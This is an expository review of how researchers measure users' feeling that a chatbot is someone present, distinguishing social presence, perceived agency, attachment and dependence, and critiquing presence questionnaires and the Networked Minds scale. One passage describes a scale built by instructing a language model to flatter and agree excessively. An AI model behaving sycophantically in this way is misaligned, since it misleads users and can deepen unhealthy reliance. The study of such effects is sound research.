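# Measuring How Far Users Experience an AI Chatbot as Someone Present

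## What it means to feel that a chatbot is someone, and how questionnaires measure it

Social presence is the feeling of being with another social being during an interaction. Researchers in Britain named the idea in the 1970s while comparing telephone calls and video links with meeting in person. Others have since used questionnaires to measure it in online classrooms, in virtual reality and with robots. Chatbots now produce the same feeling in people who know that nobody is writing back. Some of those people also come to love the chatbot, believe it has plans of its own, or rely on it more than they would like. Companies and researchers want to measure these reactions, and whether the existing presence questionnaires are suitable depends on what each reaction is.

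Ruth, an imaginary user, writes to a text chatbot most evenings. She knows it is software. She feels listened to while she types. She believes the chatbot wants to help her, and she would miss it if the company withdrew it.

### Five reactions, and how they come apart

Ruth's sense that something is listening is social presence. Her belief that the chatbot wants to help is *perceived agency*, a user's belief that the chatbot has intentions and acts on them, whether or not it does. That belief is also a form of *anthropomorphism*, which is attributing human qualities to something that is not human. Users also anthropomorphise a chatbot when they attribute warmth, humour, a conscience or feelings to it, and they can do so without believing it has intentions. Missing the chatbot can be a sign of *attachment*, an emotional bond in which the user seeks closeness, comfort or security from it, but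 people also miss things they have no such bond with. Nothing in the story shows *dependence*, which is use that the person cannot regulate and that causes distress or harm. Chatting every evening is not enough to count as dependence, but trying to stop, failing, and losing sleep or friends over it would be.

Some people report feeling that a chatbot is someone while denying that anyone is there. A man interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companions (chatbots marketed as friends or partners), said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists." He also felt close to her, so his case shows presence without belief, but not presence without attachment. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) report a case that better separates presence from attachment in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, for which 22 adults chatted for about a month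 with "Day", a companion the researchers had built. One man amused himself by feeding Day absurd claims, then stopped because "it felt like I was being mean to someone." That kind of guilt requires a sense that someone is there, but not a bond with them.

The same study bears on perceived agency. Participants knew from the consent form that Day was an AI, yet 11 of the 22 said that it sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mostly because it kept asking questions. Thirteen of the 22 referred to Day only as "it", so at least two people must have done both. A pronoun is a rough sign of how human something seems, but the overlap suggests that a user can suspect a machine of wanting something and still regard it as a machine. The suspicion was partly right, because the researchers had given Day conversational goals. When they revealed those goals at the end, participants still said that Day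 "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". Such phrases are weak evidence of belief, since people also talk this way about cars that won't start, and the same doubt applies to questionnaire statements that use them.

Behaviour is no better a guide. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which people treat AI as social. They may do so without noticing, as experiments on "computers as social actors" found in the 1990s, or knowingly, because they believe it has human characteristics. Most of the 30 users interviewed for *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) said "please" and "thank you" to a chatbot even when they were only getting a task done. Someone who does this out of habit is not attributing any human characteristics to the chatbot.

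People can also feel attached to a chatbot without believing that it is sentient. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users, half of ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, and half of Replika, a companion app. Replika users gave their chatbot a mean rating of 6.61 for love, against 2.44 among ChatGPT users, though only about 28 percent of the Replika users thought that any AI was already sentient. The two groups differed much less on moral agency, the idea that the chatbot has a sense of right and wrong (5.04 against 4.77, a gap that chance could explain). But Replika users rated their chatbot far higher on having a mind (5.74 against 3.81). The reactions are therefore distinct, though they tend to occur together. Each group had chosen its own app, so the survey cannot show whether Replika produces these reactions or attracts people already prone to them.

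It is harder to tell from the outside where attachment ends and dependence begins. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses a Reddit community in which one member wrote "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him", and another wrote that a companion made every day better but that life without him was technically possible. These comments suggest attachment without dependence, although people who have lost control of a habit often describe it in the same terms. Manoli and colleagues interviewed a woman who showed the reverse, distress about her use without affection for the chatbot. She had begun using ChatGPT for academic work but came to rely on it for everything, felt "lazy", and thought she could no longer think on her own. Her distress meets half of the definition of dependence, but the other half, being unable to regulate the use, is not established because she does not describe trying to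 cut down and failing.

Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviews 51 papers and also holds that neither frequent use nor attachment counts as dependence without impaired control or harm. Yan treats heavy use for tasks and heavy use for comfort as separate orientations, and users can keep or lose control of either. One person chose and coded all the papers, and nobody has tested the scheme as a measurement model, so it is best taken as a careful proposal.

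### From the telephone to the other party

The British Post Office, which then ran the country's telephones, funded the first research on social presence, which probably explains why that research compared communication media. John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie, in *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications* (1976), defined social presence as "the degree of salience of the other person in the interaction" and the resulting salience of the relationship, but treated it as a "quality of the medium itself". Their respondents therefore rated face-to-face talk, audio and video on pairs of opposites such as cold and warm or impersonal and personal. Taken literally, this view implies that Ruth's chatbot has the same social presence as a text exchange with her sister, because both arrive as text on a screen.

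Over the following decades, communication researchers came to see social presence as less dependent on the medium. Joseph Walther argued from the early 1990s that people adapt to whatever channel they have, so they can become as close through text as in person if they have more time. He later added that text can sometimes make them closer, because writers choose which sides of themselves to show. Gunawardena (1995) still focused on the medium, but studied how students felt about text-based computer conferences rather than the technical features of those conferences. Biocca, Harms and Burgoon (2003), in *Toward a More Robust Theory and Measure of Social Presence*, reviewed the existing theories and measures and proposed criteria for better ones. Harms and Biocca (2004), in *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence*, then tested their own scale,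 which asked respondents to rate their partner with statements such as "My partner noticed me". Only questions about the partner can show whether Ruth experiences her chatbot differently from her sister.

The change did not settle what the term covers. *Re-examining Social Presence*, by Terry and Doolittle, finds no stable consensus among definitions, which range from attributes of media to a state that participants experience. The broader definitions are a problem for chatbots because they overlap with other concepts. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*, by Oh, Bailenson and Welch (2018), reports that Short and his co-authors made intimacy, the feeling of connectedness, a core component, which overlaps with attachment. It also cites a later formulation by Frank Biocca in which social presence depends on easy access to the other's intelligence and intentions, which overlaps with perceived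 agency. Neither overlap did much harm when the other party was human, since people do have intentions and nobody needed to measure whether users believed in them. With a chatbot, that belief is one of the things researchers need to measure, so a usable definition of social presence has to exclude it and keep only the feeling of company.

Social presence also differs from *spatial presence*, the feeling of being in a place that a medium depicts, such as a virtual room. A visitor to an empty virtual cathedral may feel strong spatial presence but no social presence. One of the Replika users in Manoli and colleagues' interviews takes his companion, on his phone, for walks in a real park. He feels accompanied but doesn't feel that he is anywhere other than the park. A plain text chatbot doesn't depict a place, so the questions about "being there" that virtual-reality researchers routinely ask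 don't apply to its users.

### How a scale turns answers into a score

Each of the five reactions is a *construct*, the psychological quality a scale is meant to measure, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer it from *items*, the single statements or questions that make up the scale. Ruth might see four:

- During the conversation I felt that someone was there.
- I felt listened to.
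- When I am upset, I turn to the chatbot.
- I would miss the chatbot if it were gone.

She answers each on a fixed response format, commonly seven points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, a primer for health and social researchers, Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018) note that formats with two or three points give less reliable answers than those with five to seven, and that the gain levels off after seven. The researcher then usually averages the answers, which reduces the effect of an unusual reading of any one item, such as taking "miss" to mean mild inconvenience.

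Suppose Ruth answers 6, 6, 2 and 5. Her first two answers average 6, which indicates strong presence, and her last two average 3.5, which indicates a middling bond. The average of all four is 4.75, which describes neither. To decide which items belong together, researchers use *factor analysis*, a statistical method that tests how many constructs a set of items reflects. They give the items to a large sample and look at which answers rise and fall together from person to person. If people who agree with the first item also tend to agree with the second, but those answers don't predict their answers to the last two, the analysis returns two groups of items, or factors. It shows which items vary together but not why, so researchers must name the factors themselves.

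Researchers developing a questionnaire start with more items than they need. Boateng and colleagues recommend a pool at least twice as long as the intended scale, and about ten respondents per item or 200 to 300 people in all. Researchers use an exploratory factor analysis to find a possible structure, then test it with a confirmatory analysis on fresh data, either from new people or from a second survey at least three months later. The choice of sample can determine how many factors they find. Among devoted companion users, those who feel the most company may also be the most attached, in which case all four of Ruth's items could load on a single factor. In a mixed group that includes people who use a chatbot for spreadsheets, the same items might form clearly separate factors.

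### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which scores are free of random error, such as error from misread questions or hurried answers. Within one sitting, items meant to measure the same construct should draw similar answers. Researchers usually summarize this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, an estimate from 0 to 1 based on how strongly the items correlate. Test-retest reliability is the degree to which the same people get similar scores across sittings if nothing about them has changed.

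A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing. Answers to ten rewordings of "I enjoy using the chatbot" would be highly consistent, but they wouldn't measure attachment. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of the scores, so a scale can be valid for one use and not for another. The same attachment scores might support the claim that one group of users feels closer to its chatbot than another does, without supporting the claim that a particular user has a problem.

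Evidence of validity comes in several kinds. For content validity, experts and ordinary users judge whether the items cover the construct and leave out related ones. Convergent validity means that the scores agree with another measure of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that the scale differs from scales of other constructs. It is especially important for chatbots because the reactions tend to rise together, as the Replika figures show. Researchers can also compare groups that ought to differ, such as people who use a chatbot as a partner and people who use it as a calculator. For criterion validity, they compare scores with something outside the questionnaire. It is concurrent if the comparison is with an accepted standard measured at about the same time, and predictive if the scores forecast a later event, such as users failing to keep to a limit they set themselves.

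### Passing states and lasting traits

A *state* is a passing condition, such as feeling listened to during one conversation, while a *trait* is a lasting disposition, such as a general readiness to see minds in machines. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (Stefana, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to decide which they want to measure while defining the construct, because the choice affects the item wording, response format and statistics.

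Social presence is almost by definition a state, since it belongs to an interaction. Attachment is between a state and a trait, because the bond outlasts the conversation but can form in weeks and fade within a year. Anthropomorphism can be either. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) builds on a 2007 theory by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, in which people humanise things more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, when they want to predict what the thing will do, and when they lack human company. All three conditions vary between people and, for the same person, from week to week.

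Even a belief about what the chatbot is may come and go. One man interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said that when he is low he starts to think his companion is a real person who can help him, and that this is wrong. Interviewees in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) swung between treating the AI as a partner and as "just a machine". The answer can therefore depend on when a researcher asks. Users asked right after a conversation report their experience, while the same users asked the next morning report their considered opinion. A questionnaire item should specify whether it concerns the last conversation, the past two weeks or life in general.

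The distinction also affects how to interpret a change in score. If Ruth's score on a social presence scale falls from 6 to 3 between Monday and Thursday because Thursday's conversation was dull, the scale may be working correctly. The same fall on a scale of her general tendency to humanise machines would look like measurement error, because that tendency should change little in a few days.

### Two jobs for the same questionnaire

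A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot wants to know, before release, which one evokes more presence or a stronger belief that it has intentions. A sensible study assigns people to versions at random and questions them after they have used one. Random error in individual answers matters little because it largely averages out over a few hundred people. The scale must be sensitive to differences between the chatbots, and answers to items that merely identify people who humanise everything will barely differ between versions. Scales are usually built to distinguish people instead. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* describes how researchers developing personality instruments keep the items that correlate with one another and average them to rank individuals. Comparison also needs measurement invariance, which is evidence that a scale works the same way across groups, languages,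 products or dates. For example, "It remembered what I told it" means something different for a chatbot with stored memories than for one without.

Some researchers now build scales around differences between chatbots from the start. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures flattery and excessive agreement, not presence. The researchers instructed a language model to be agreeable in some conversations and to challenge the user in others. An earlier study had confirmed that people perceived the two kinds as very different, so the team could test its 16 candidate items against a known contrast. Researchers studying presence don't have a contrast like this. A developer can make a chatbot chattier or give it a name, but whether that raises presence is still in question.

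In monitoring, the company or an outside researcher questions the same users over months to see whether attachment is deepening or use is slipping out of control. Usage logs are not enough to show this, because a contented user and a desperate one can spend the same number of hours with a chatbot. Waiting for complaints is also risky. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in August 2025, it learned from the outcry how many people minded, and temporarily brought the model back. A monitoring scale must give stable scores when the user has not changed, and it needs *responsiveness*, the ability to detect real change in the same person over time. Random error is a serious problem when anyone plans to act on one person's score, because it cannot be averaged out across a group. Yan concludes that the present evidence supports monitoring but not clinical thresholds, so a rise in Ruth's score could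 be a reason to ask her how things are going, but not yet to diagnose her.

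## Whether a questionnaire can measure presence at all

Using a questionnaire to compare chatbots or monitor users assumes that people's answers reflect something they felt while chatting. Virtual reality researchers studying spatial presence have argued about this assumption since the late 1990s. Their main worry, which applies to any questionnaire about a feeling, is that respondents may not have had the feeling until a researcher asked about it.

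### Three questionnaires and what they count as presence

Presence researchers most often use the Presence Questionnaire, which came from the US Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences. In *Measuring Presence in Virtual Environments*, Witmer and Singer (1998) define presence as the experience of being in one place while physically in another. They hold that it requires involvement, which comes from concentrating on a coherent set of events, and immersion, the perception of being enveloped by an environment and interacting with it. To write the questionnaire, they listed things that earlier authors expected to produce presence, such as control over events, rich sensory information and freedom from distraction, and turned most of them into questions. Respondents rate 32 items on a seven-point scale, including "How much were you able to control events?" and "How closely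 were you able to examine objects?"

Mel Slater, Martin Usoh and Anthony Steed wrote a much shorter questionnaire, known by their initials as SUS. Its six items cover three themes: how strongly people felt they were in the virtual place, how far it became their reality, and whether they remember it as images they saw or as "somewhere that you visited". The team often scored it by counting only the answers of 6 or 7, so someone who answers 5 throughout gets zero.

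Thomas Schubert, Frank Friedmann and Holger Regenbrecht (2001) used factor analysis to build the Igroup Presence Questionnaire and found three groups of items. The first concerns spatial presence ("Somehow I felt that the virtual world surrounded me"), the second concerns involvement ("I was completely captivated by the virtual world"), and the third concerns how real the world seemed.

The three can give different results for the same person. A visitor who struggles with the joystick but feels that she is standing in the building would score low on Witmer and Singer's questionnaire and high on SUS.

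### Questions about the machine

Slater (1999) objected to the Army questionnaire soon after it appeared, writing in *Measuring Presence* that he would never use it to study presence, though he was sure it could teach researchers something about virtual environments. He used "immersion" for properties of the system, which an engineer can describe without asking anyone how they feel, while Witmer and Singer used it for the person's response. He came to think that this difference in wording reflected a deeper disagreement about method. Witmer and Singer's items collect opinions about the supposed causes of presence, and none concerns the sensation of being there. A respondent can accurately answer "How much delay did you experience between your actions and expected outcomes?" without ever having felt present. Researchers also can't use the total score to test whether delay reduces presence,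 because the total includes the rating of delay.

The two sides also disagreed about the statistics. Witmer and Singer had combined four experiments with 152 students and found that most items correlated with the total score, which they took as a sign that the items measure a single construct. Part of any such correlation is automatic, since the total includes the item. Witmer and Singer reported an alpha of 0.81 for the full questionnaire. If the 32 items vary about equally, that alpha implies that the total's standard deviation is roughly twelve times that of one item, so an item unrelated to all the others would still correlate with the total at about 0.08. The correlations they counted as significant ran from 0.30 to 0.62, too high for this effect to explain. Singer and Witmer (1999), in *On Selecting the Right Yardstick*, removed each item from the total before correlating the two, and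 reported that the items still correlated significantly.

That answers the arithmetic but not Slater's main complaint. People who use a well-made system will tend to rate its controls, graphics and speed highly together, so the items would correlate even if none of them had anything to do with presence. Singer and Witmer also replied that Slater accepted the conceptual basis of their questionnaire, and that a model centred on equipment should not constrain researchers. They have a point about equipment, because two people wearing the same headset can differ in how much control they feel. That difference is psychological, but feeling in control is not the same as feeling that you are somewhere.

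One of Witmer and Singer's own experiments also counts against their questionnaire. They expected participants who could look around by turning their heads to report more presence than those who could only use a joystick, but found no significant difference. In *A Separate Reality* (2022), a review of presence research, Slater and his colleagues argue that the illusion of being in a place arises because the images change as the body moves, just as they would in reality. If they are right, head movement should strongly affect presence, and the questionnaire failed to detect this.

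A developer could easily repeat the mistake with a chatbot. "The replies came quickly" and "The conversation flowed naturally" describe possible causes of social presence. If a presence scale includes them, a faster and more fluent version of the chatbot will score higher whether or not users felt accompanied. Items on engagement raise a similar problem. *A Separate Reality* points out that people who are bored in a real place still feel that they are in it. People can also be bored by a sister on the telephone without doubting that she is there. Ruth's dull Thursday conversation might well have weakened her feeling of company, but an item about boredom would not show whether it had.

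### The real office

In *Using Presence Questionnaires in Reality*, Usoh, Catena and colleagues (2000) tested whether presence questionnaires can distinguish a real place from a virtual one. Ten people searched for a box in a real office and ten others searched for one in a virtual copy of it. Both groups then filled in Witmer and Singer's questionnaire and SUS. If the questionnaires measure presence, the people in the real office should have scored higher. The two groups did not differ significantly on Witmer and Singer's questionnaire, and the mean for the real office was only marginally higher on SUS.

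With ten people in each group, a study will reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations. A larger study might well have found a difference. But the difference between being in a room and seeing one through a headset should be very large, so the small sample only partly explains why this study did not find one.

Witmer and Singer's definition suggests another reply. They hold that presence varies in physical places too, because attention drifts to memories, daydreams and plans. On that view, someone hunting absent-mindedly for a box in a familiar kind of room could be less present than someone absorbed in a novel headset. This reply defends the scores by treating them as a measure of attention, but most people would not understand "being there" that way.

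The two groups may also have used the scale differently. People in the virtual office may have compared it with other computer graphics and rated it generously, whereas people in the real office had to make sense of an odd question about an ordinary room. Usoh and colleagues concluded that such questionnaires may be useful when everyone experiences the same kind of environment, but that their use across different kinds is doubtful. Similarly, comparing two versions of one chatbot is safer than comparing Ruth's chatbot with her sister. If Ruth gives both a 6, she may be rating the chatbot against other computer programs rather than against people.

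### The colourful day

Slater (2004), in *How Colorful Was Your Day?*, examined the questionnaire method as a whole rather than a single questionnaire. He invented a quality, the "colourfulness" of a day, and asked 74 people online about the previous day. His argument begins with the claim that people will answer questions about a quality a researcher has just made up. This claim is hard to dispute, since the respondents did answer, and Galvan Debarba adds in a commentary on the paper that their answers did not cluster around the middle of the scale, as they might have if respondents had found the questions meaningless.

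Slater next observes that the answers followed a consistent pattern. People who had accomplished their tasks reported more colourful days, and people who reported more colourful days also tended to rate them as good, pleasant and not frustrating. Presence researchers report the same kind of result when they find that presence correlates with better performance or less sickness.

The argument's weakest assumption is that colourfulness played no part in anyone's mind before the questions arrived. English speakers talk of colourful characters and colourful lives, so a respondent who has never called a day colourful can guess that the word means something like lively or enjoyable, and answer accordingly. Such a person reports something real, how good the day was, under a name that Slater supplied. On this reading, the study showed that orderly answers can come from a quality other than the one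 named on the questionnaire, which is just as damaging to a presence scale as questions that create the feeling they ask about. Witmer and Singer describe an early survey in which Woodrow Barfield and Suzanne Weghorst asked people directly about "presence" after a virtual flight. The answers were associated with enjoyment, so some respondents may have been reporting how much they enjoyed the flight.

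Slater infers from these observations that orderly statistics can't establish that a quality exists. The inference is sound, since a test that an invented quality passes can't distinguish real qualities from invented ones. A high alpha is therefore no evidence that respondents felt anything before they read the items. Showing that scores respond to an experiment isn't enough either, because sending half the respondents to a funfair would presumably lead them to rate their days as more colourful. A more demanding test would use a change that should raise presence without raising enjoyment, or the reverse, and check that the scores follow presence.

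The argument's last step, that presence researchers have nothing better than statistics of this kind, is too strong. Witmer and Singer predicted some relationships in advance. People with more symptoms of simulator sickness, the nausea and disorientation that virtual environments can cause, reported less presence (a correlation of −0.43), and people who become absorbed easily reported slightly more (0.24). But nausea lowers almost any rating of an experience, so a scale of general satisfaction would have shown the first correlation too. Slater knew of better evidence, including heart rates, and concluded only that questionnaires given after the experience can't establish presence *on their own*. By Galvan Debarba's account, he still considered them suitable for generating hypotheses.

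There is less reason to doubt that some chatbot users feel someone is present. Members of the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* wrote about their companions without a researcher prompting them. But their posts don't show that any particular questionnaire respondent had the feeling. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets may form an opinion only when they read the item "I felt that someone was there."

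### Measuring presence without a rating scale

In the best-known physiological experiment, Michael Meehan and colleagues (2002) measured people's heart rates at the edge of a virtual precipice, reasoning that people who feel they are there will react as they would to a real drop. This method avoids planting the idea of presence in people's minds, but it works only where the virtual scene should frighten or excite them. Grassini and Laumann (2020), in *Questionnaire Measures and Physiological Correlates of Presence*, reviewed studies from 2002 to 2019 and found that the physiological results were often ambiguous or unreplicated. A researcher could record the heart rate of someone using a text chatbot, but there is no reason to expect it to change during an ordinary conversation about dinner. If Ruth's pulse rises when the chatbot mentions her late father, the mention of him is enough to explain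 it, whether or not she experiences the chatbot as someone present.

Behavioural measures of presence have problems too. People in virtual reality tend to keep the same distances from virtual characters as from real people, and they back away when a character comes too close. Sterna and Zibrek (2021), in *Psychology in Virtual Reality*, caution that researchers have not properly validated such measures of social presence. The distance also depends on the character's facial expression and on the gender of both parties, so researchers need to control for these. Text has no physical distance, and its nearest equivalents are politeness, reply times, message length and saying goodbye. These are poor evidence of presence, since people may say "please" to get a task done. The difficulty also depends partly on how presence is defined. *How we experience immersive virtual environments* (2009), also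 by Slater and colleagues, treats presence as rooted in how people respond to their surroundings. Under that definition, backing away comes close to being presence, but a chatbot user's habitual "please" would also count as a sign of company even if the user felt none.

Slater and Steed proposed in 2000 that participants report *breaks in presence*, the moments when they suddenly notice the real world again, for example because the image stutters or they bump into a wall. Participants don't need to understand the word "presence" to report a break, but they may forget to report one, or invent one because they think the researcher expects it. With a chatbot, breaks are likely when it forgets a name, repeats a paragraph or recites a stock disclaimer about being an AI. Users could mark these in the transcript afterwards or press a button at the time. But counting breaks only works if users normally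 feel presence, as Slater and his colleagues assume they do in a good headset. The spreadsheet user may report no breaks because they never felt presence, and would get the same count as someone who felt accompanied throughout.

Another method borrows from research on colour vision, in which people mix coloured lights to match a target instead of rating how red it looks. *A Separate Reality* describes a 2010 experiment that applied this method to virtual environments. Participants spent time in the best version of an environment, paying attention to their feeling of being there. They later started from a poor version and improved one feature at a time, such as the lighting or the field of view, until they had the same feeling again. Other participants attended instead to whether the events seemed to be really happening, and they chose different improvements. This difference is hard to explain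 if both groups were simply matching how much they had liked the experience. A developer could adapt the method by letting people adjust a chatbot's memory, tone and typing pauses until it feels as much like someone as a reference version did. Asking people to attend to that feeling would still suggest the idea to them, so removing the rating scale does not fully answer Slater's objection.

The alternative that transfers most easily to chatbots is to let people describe the experience before showing them any questionnaire item. Slater's team asked participants to write a short essay about a virtual rock concert. In a pilot study with 20 people, about half believed that members of the virtual audience were staring at them or otherwise behaving in ways nobody had programmed, and some women found it frightening. No presence questionnaire would have included an item on that. Chatbot users can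 write their descriptions in the chat window, and a researcher can count how many mention company unprompted. Short or careless answers limit what this can show, and some people who felt accompanied won't think to mention it.

How well these measures agree with questionnaires remains unclear. In one encouraging case, Magalie Ochs and colleagues (2022) used features of doctors' speech, such as sentence length, to predict how much presence the doctors reported in a virtual consultation where they delivered bad news to a patient. Most studies don't allow such a comparison: Kukshinov, Tu and colleagues (2025) analysed 397 studies in *Widespread yet Unreliable* and found that only 28 added a measure other than a questionnaire. Sterna and Zibrek note that researchers who regard social presence as a thought or perception would validate behavioural measures by correlating them with questionnaires,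 which is circular if the questionnaires themselves are in doubt. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the two measures could fail for different reasons, such as when a change in the chatbot shifts both users' ratings and their unprompted descriptions.

### Spatial items in a text chat

Even if these disputes had ended in favour of the questionnaires, most of their items would not survive the move to text.

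| Item | Source | What it means to someone using a text chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| How compelling the sense of moving around inside the environment was | Witmer and Singer | Nothing, since the user does not move |
| How closely one could examine objects | Witmer and Singer | Nothing, unless the user counts words as objects |
| Whether the virtual world seemed to surround the respondent | Igroup | Nothing, since there is no world on the screen |
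| Whether the place is remembered as images seen or somewhere visited | SUS | Neither answer fits a conversation |
| How responsive the environment was to the user's actions | Witmer and Singer | How quickly or how relevantly the chatbot replied |
| How natural the interactions seemed | Witmer and Singer | How well the chatbot writes |
| How aware one was of events in the real world | Witmer and Singer | Much the same as in virtual reality, but it reflects absorption |
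| Whether one lost track of time | Witmer and Singer | Much the same, and it applies equally to a crossword |

The items in the first four rows would cause the most obvious problems, because respondents would leave them blank or guess. The next two are riskier, because people can answer them easily and the answers look sensible, even though the items measure the chatbot's quality instead of presence. The last two keep their meaning, but Witmer and Singer dropped both when they cut their questionnaire to 19 items, because neither improved its reliability.

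One remedy is to delete the items that don't apply, as virtual reality researchers often do. Kukshinov and colleagues found that researchers had modified the questionnaire in 257 of the 397 studies, usually by dropping items, and that only 14 studies reported validating the modified version. In 20 cases, researchers removed items on sound or touch because the items seemed irrelevant or the environment had neither feature. But if sound helps people feel present, we should expect less presence without it, and deleting the question hides that. Kukshinov and colleagues conclude that presence questionnaires are not valid and reliable measures. Their evidence is about careless use, so it doesn't by itself show that the original versions fail. It does show that readers can't rely on a paper's citation of a well-known questionnaire to know which questions participants answered. A chatbot version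 without the items on movement, objects and surroundings would have few questions left.

Role-play is an exception, because text can depict a place, such as a tavern. John and Eva Waterworth argue that this is not presence, since readers must construct the scene in their heads, while a virtual world appears to the senses and is the same for everyone who enters it. John Waterworth adds that researchers know how to measure perceptual illusions objectively, which they don't know how to do for an imagined tavern. Someone who defines presence by the feeling alone could still count the user's sense of being in the tavern. An item such as "I felt I was in the place described" would then make sense, but it would not show whether the user felt that anyone else was there.

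## Choosing a scale of social presence

Sterna and Zibrek counted roughly 40 social presence questionnaires in the studies that Oh and colleagues reviewed, and noted that researchers had put most of them together for a single project and had properly tested only a few. Someone studying text chatbots has four realistic options: the Networked Minds scale, which its developers tested on conversations between people; the Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire, which is intended for machines of every kind; a scale for social robots; and the short sets of items that researchers write or borrow as they need them. A good choice would measure Ruth's feeling that something is listening to her, but not her belief that it wants to help.

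### The Networked Minds scale

Harms and Biocca hold that people feel they are with someone partly because the other person seems aware of them. Nearly every item in their scale about the respondent therefore has a matching item about the partner, and people rate both from 1 to 7. The 36 items are divided equally into six subscales.

| Subscale | Item about oneself | Its mirror image | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
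| Co-presence (not being alone, being aware of each other) | I noticed my partner | My partner noticed me | 0.84 |
| Attention given and received | I remained focused on my partner throughout our interaction | My partner remained focused on me throughout our interaction | 0.81 |
| Message understanding | It was easy to understand my partner | My partner found it easy to understand me | 0.87 |
| Emotional understanding | I could tell how my partner felt | My partner could tell how I felt | 0.86 |
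| Emotional interdependence | I was sometimes influenced by my partner's moods | My partner was sometimes influenced by my moods | 0.85 |
| Behavioural interdependence | My behavior was closely tied to my partner's behavior | My partner's behavior was closely tied to my behavior | 0.82 |

Harms and Biocca began with 88 items. Five social presence researchers removed items that were repetitive, confusing, or about a lasting trait of the person rather than the interaction, which left 69. A pilot study with 76 people was inconclusive but showed which wordings caused trouble. Harms and Biocca then chose 50 items and wrote a mirror image of each, making 100.

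Harms and Biocca gave all 100 items to 240 students who had each just spent five minutes getting to know a stranger. The researchers introduced the stranger as another student, but the stranger was a confederate who was in on the study. Students were randomly assigned to meet the confederate face to face, type to them through AOL Instant Messenger, or talk over a video link. Harms and Biocca kept 36 items and dropped the rest because they were unreliable, matched their mirror-image items poorly or had confused people. Answers to the remaining items fell into the six predicted groups. Because the researchers chose the items and tested the structure on the same 240 people, the alphas and the fit are probably somewhat inflated.

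The next test was whether the scores matched what theory predicts. Students who met face to face scored significantly higher than the others on four of the six subscales, including co-presence, where they averaged 5.11 against 4.51. The difference was not significant on the other two, one of which was emotional interdependence.

Text did not score significantly below video on any subscale and scored higher on two, although most theories predict more presence over video, which carries faces and voices. The table comparing the two media labels these subscales message understanding (4.46 for text, 4.08 for video) and emotional understanding (4.82 and 4.42). The body of the paper instead labels the first pair of figures behavioural interdependence and the second message understanding, and the overall averages printed beside the items fit those labels. Message understanding is one of the two subscales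 under either labelling, but the other is uncertain.

### Two readings of the text result

Harms and Biocca suggested that their scale might not be sensitive enough to detect differences between media, or that the differences that theory predicts might not exist or might be in the opposite direction.

Other research suggests that Networked Minds may lack sensitivity. Oh and colleagues found that studies comparing text with audio, video or avatars generally report the least presence for text when everyone has the same amount of time. In one experiment they describe, by Bente and colleagues (2008), people worked together to choose the best of six job applicants, and those using text chat felt significantly less presence than those using audio, video or avatars. If Networked Minds fails to show a difference that appears on other questionnaires, similar scores for two versions of a text chatbot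 are weak evidence that users experience them alike, because the versions will usually differ far less than typing differs from a video call.

The scale did, however, separate face-to-face conversation from the rest. Text and video scored almost the same on co-presence (4.50 and 4.53), and the study was large enough for that result to be informative. A rough calculation from the published means and spreads, assuming 80 students in each group, suggests that video's true advantage was at most about 0.3 points, half the gap between face-to-face and mediated conversation.

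The other reading is that the students did feel as much company in text. More than 95 percent had used the messaging program before, while most had never used the video software, so some may have been more at ease typing. Richer media also don't reliably add presence. Of the nine studies that Oh and colleagues found comparing audio alone with audio and video, only four reported more presence with video. If this reading is right, a text chatbot can make people feel about as accompanied as one with a voice or a face, and a company can't assume plain text keeps presence low.

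A mixture of the two is more likely than either alone. Typed words don't crackle or lag, and readers can reread them, which would explain why text scored higher on message understanding. An item such as "It was easy to understand my partner" may measure the clarity of the channel more than the feeling of company. Current chatbots write clearly, so they would score well on this subscale even with users who feel quite alone, and researchers should at least report it separately.

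A larger problem for chatbot research is that every student in the 2004 study had a human partner, so the study tested whether scores change with the medium, not whether they change when the partner is not human. Oh and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that compared a character people believed was controlled by a human with one they believed was run by a computer. Six found more presence with the supposed human, including four of the five studies published before 2010 but only two of the seven later ones. Presence may depend little on what people believe about the other party, as the case of the man who still felt that his virtual companion existed suggests. Or the questionnaires may not have been sensitive enough to detect the difference.

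### Four items reworded for a chatbot

Researchers already use Networked Minds with artificial partners, but they tend to alter it first. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of a talking agent, left out behavioural interdependence because participants did no joint task with the agent. That reason is not very convincing, since the items concern responding to what the partner does, which people do in any conversation. *Towards an Engagement-Aware Attentive Artificial Listener for Multi-Party Interactions*, a study of two robots, replaced emotional interdependence with questions about attentive listening, because the researchers varied how attentive the robots seemed, not their mood. Adding the listening answers to a presence total would create the problem Slater saw with ratings of delay, since the total would then include what the researchers varied.

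The obvious change for a chatbot is to replace "my partner" with "the chatbot". This works less well than it looks.

| Original item | With "the chatbot" swapped in | A wording that users can answer | What the new wording measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| My partner noticed me | The chatbot noticed me | It felt as if someone had noticed me | The feeling of company |
| I could tell how my partner felt | I could tell how the chatbot felt | I could tell what mood the chatbot's messages conveyed | The chatbot's style |
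| My partner was easily distracted from me when other things were going on | The chatbot was easily distracted from me when other things were going on | The chatbot lost track of what I was saying | How well the software follows a conversation |
| It was easy to understand my partner | It was easy to understand the chatbot | The swapped wording will do | How clearly the chatbot writes |

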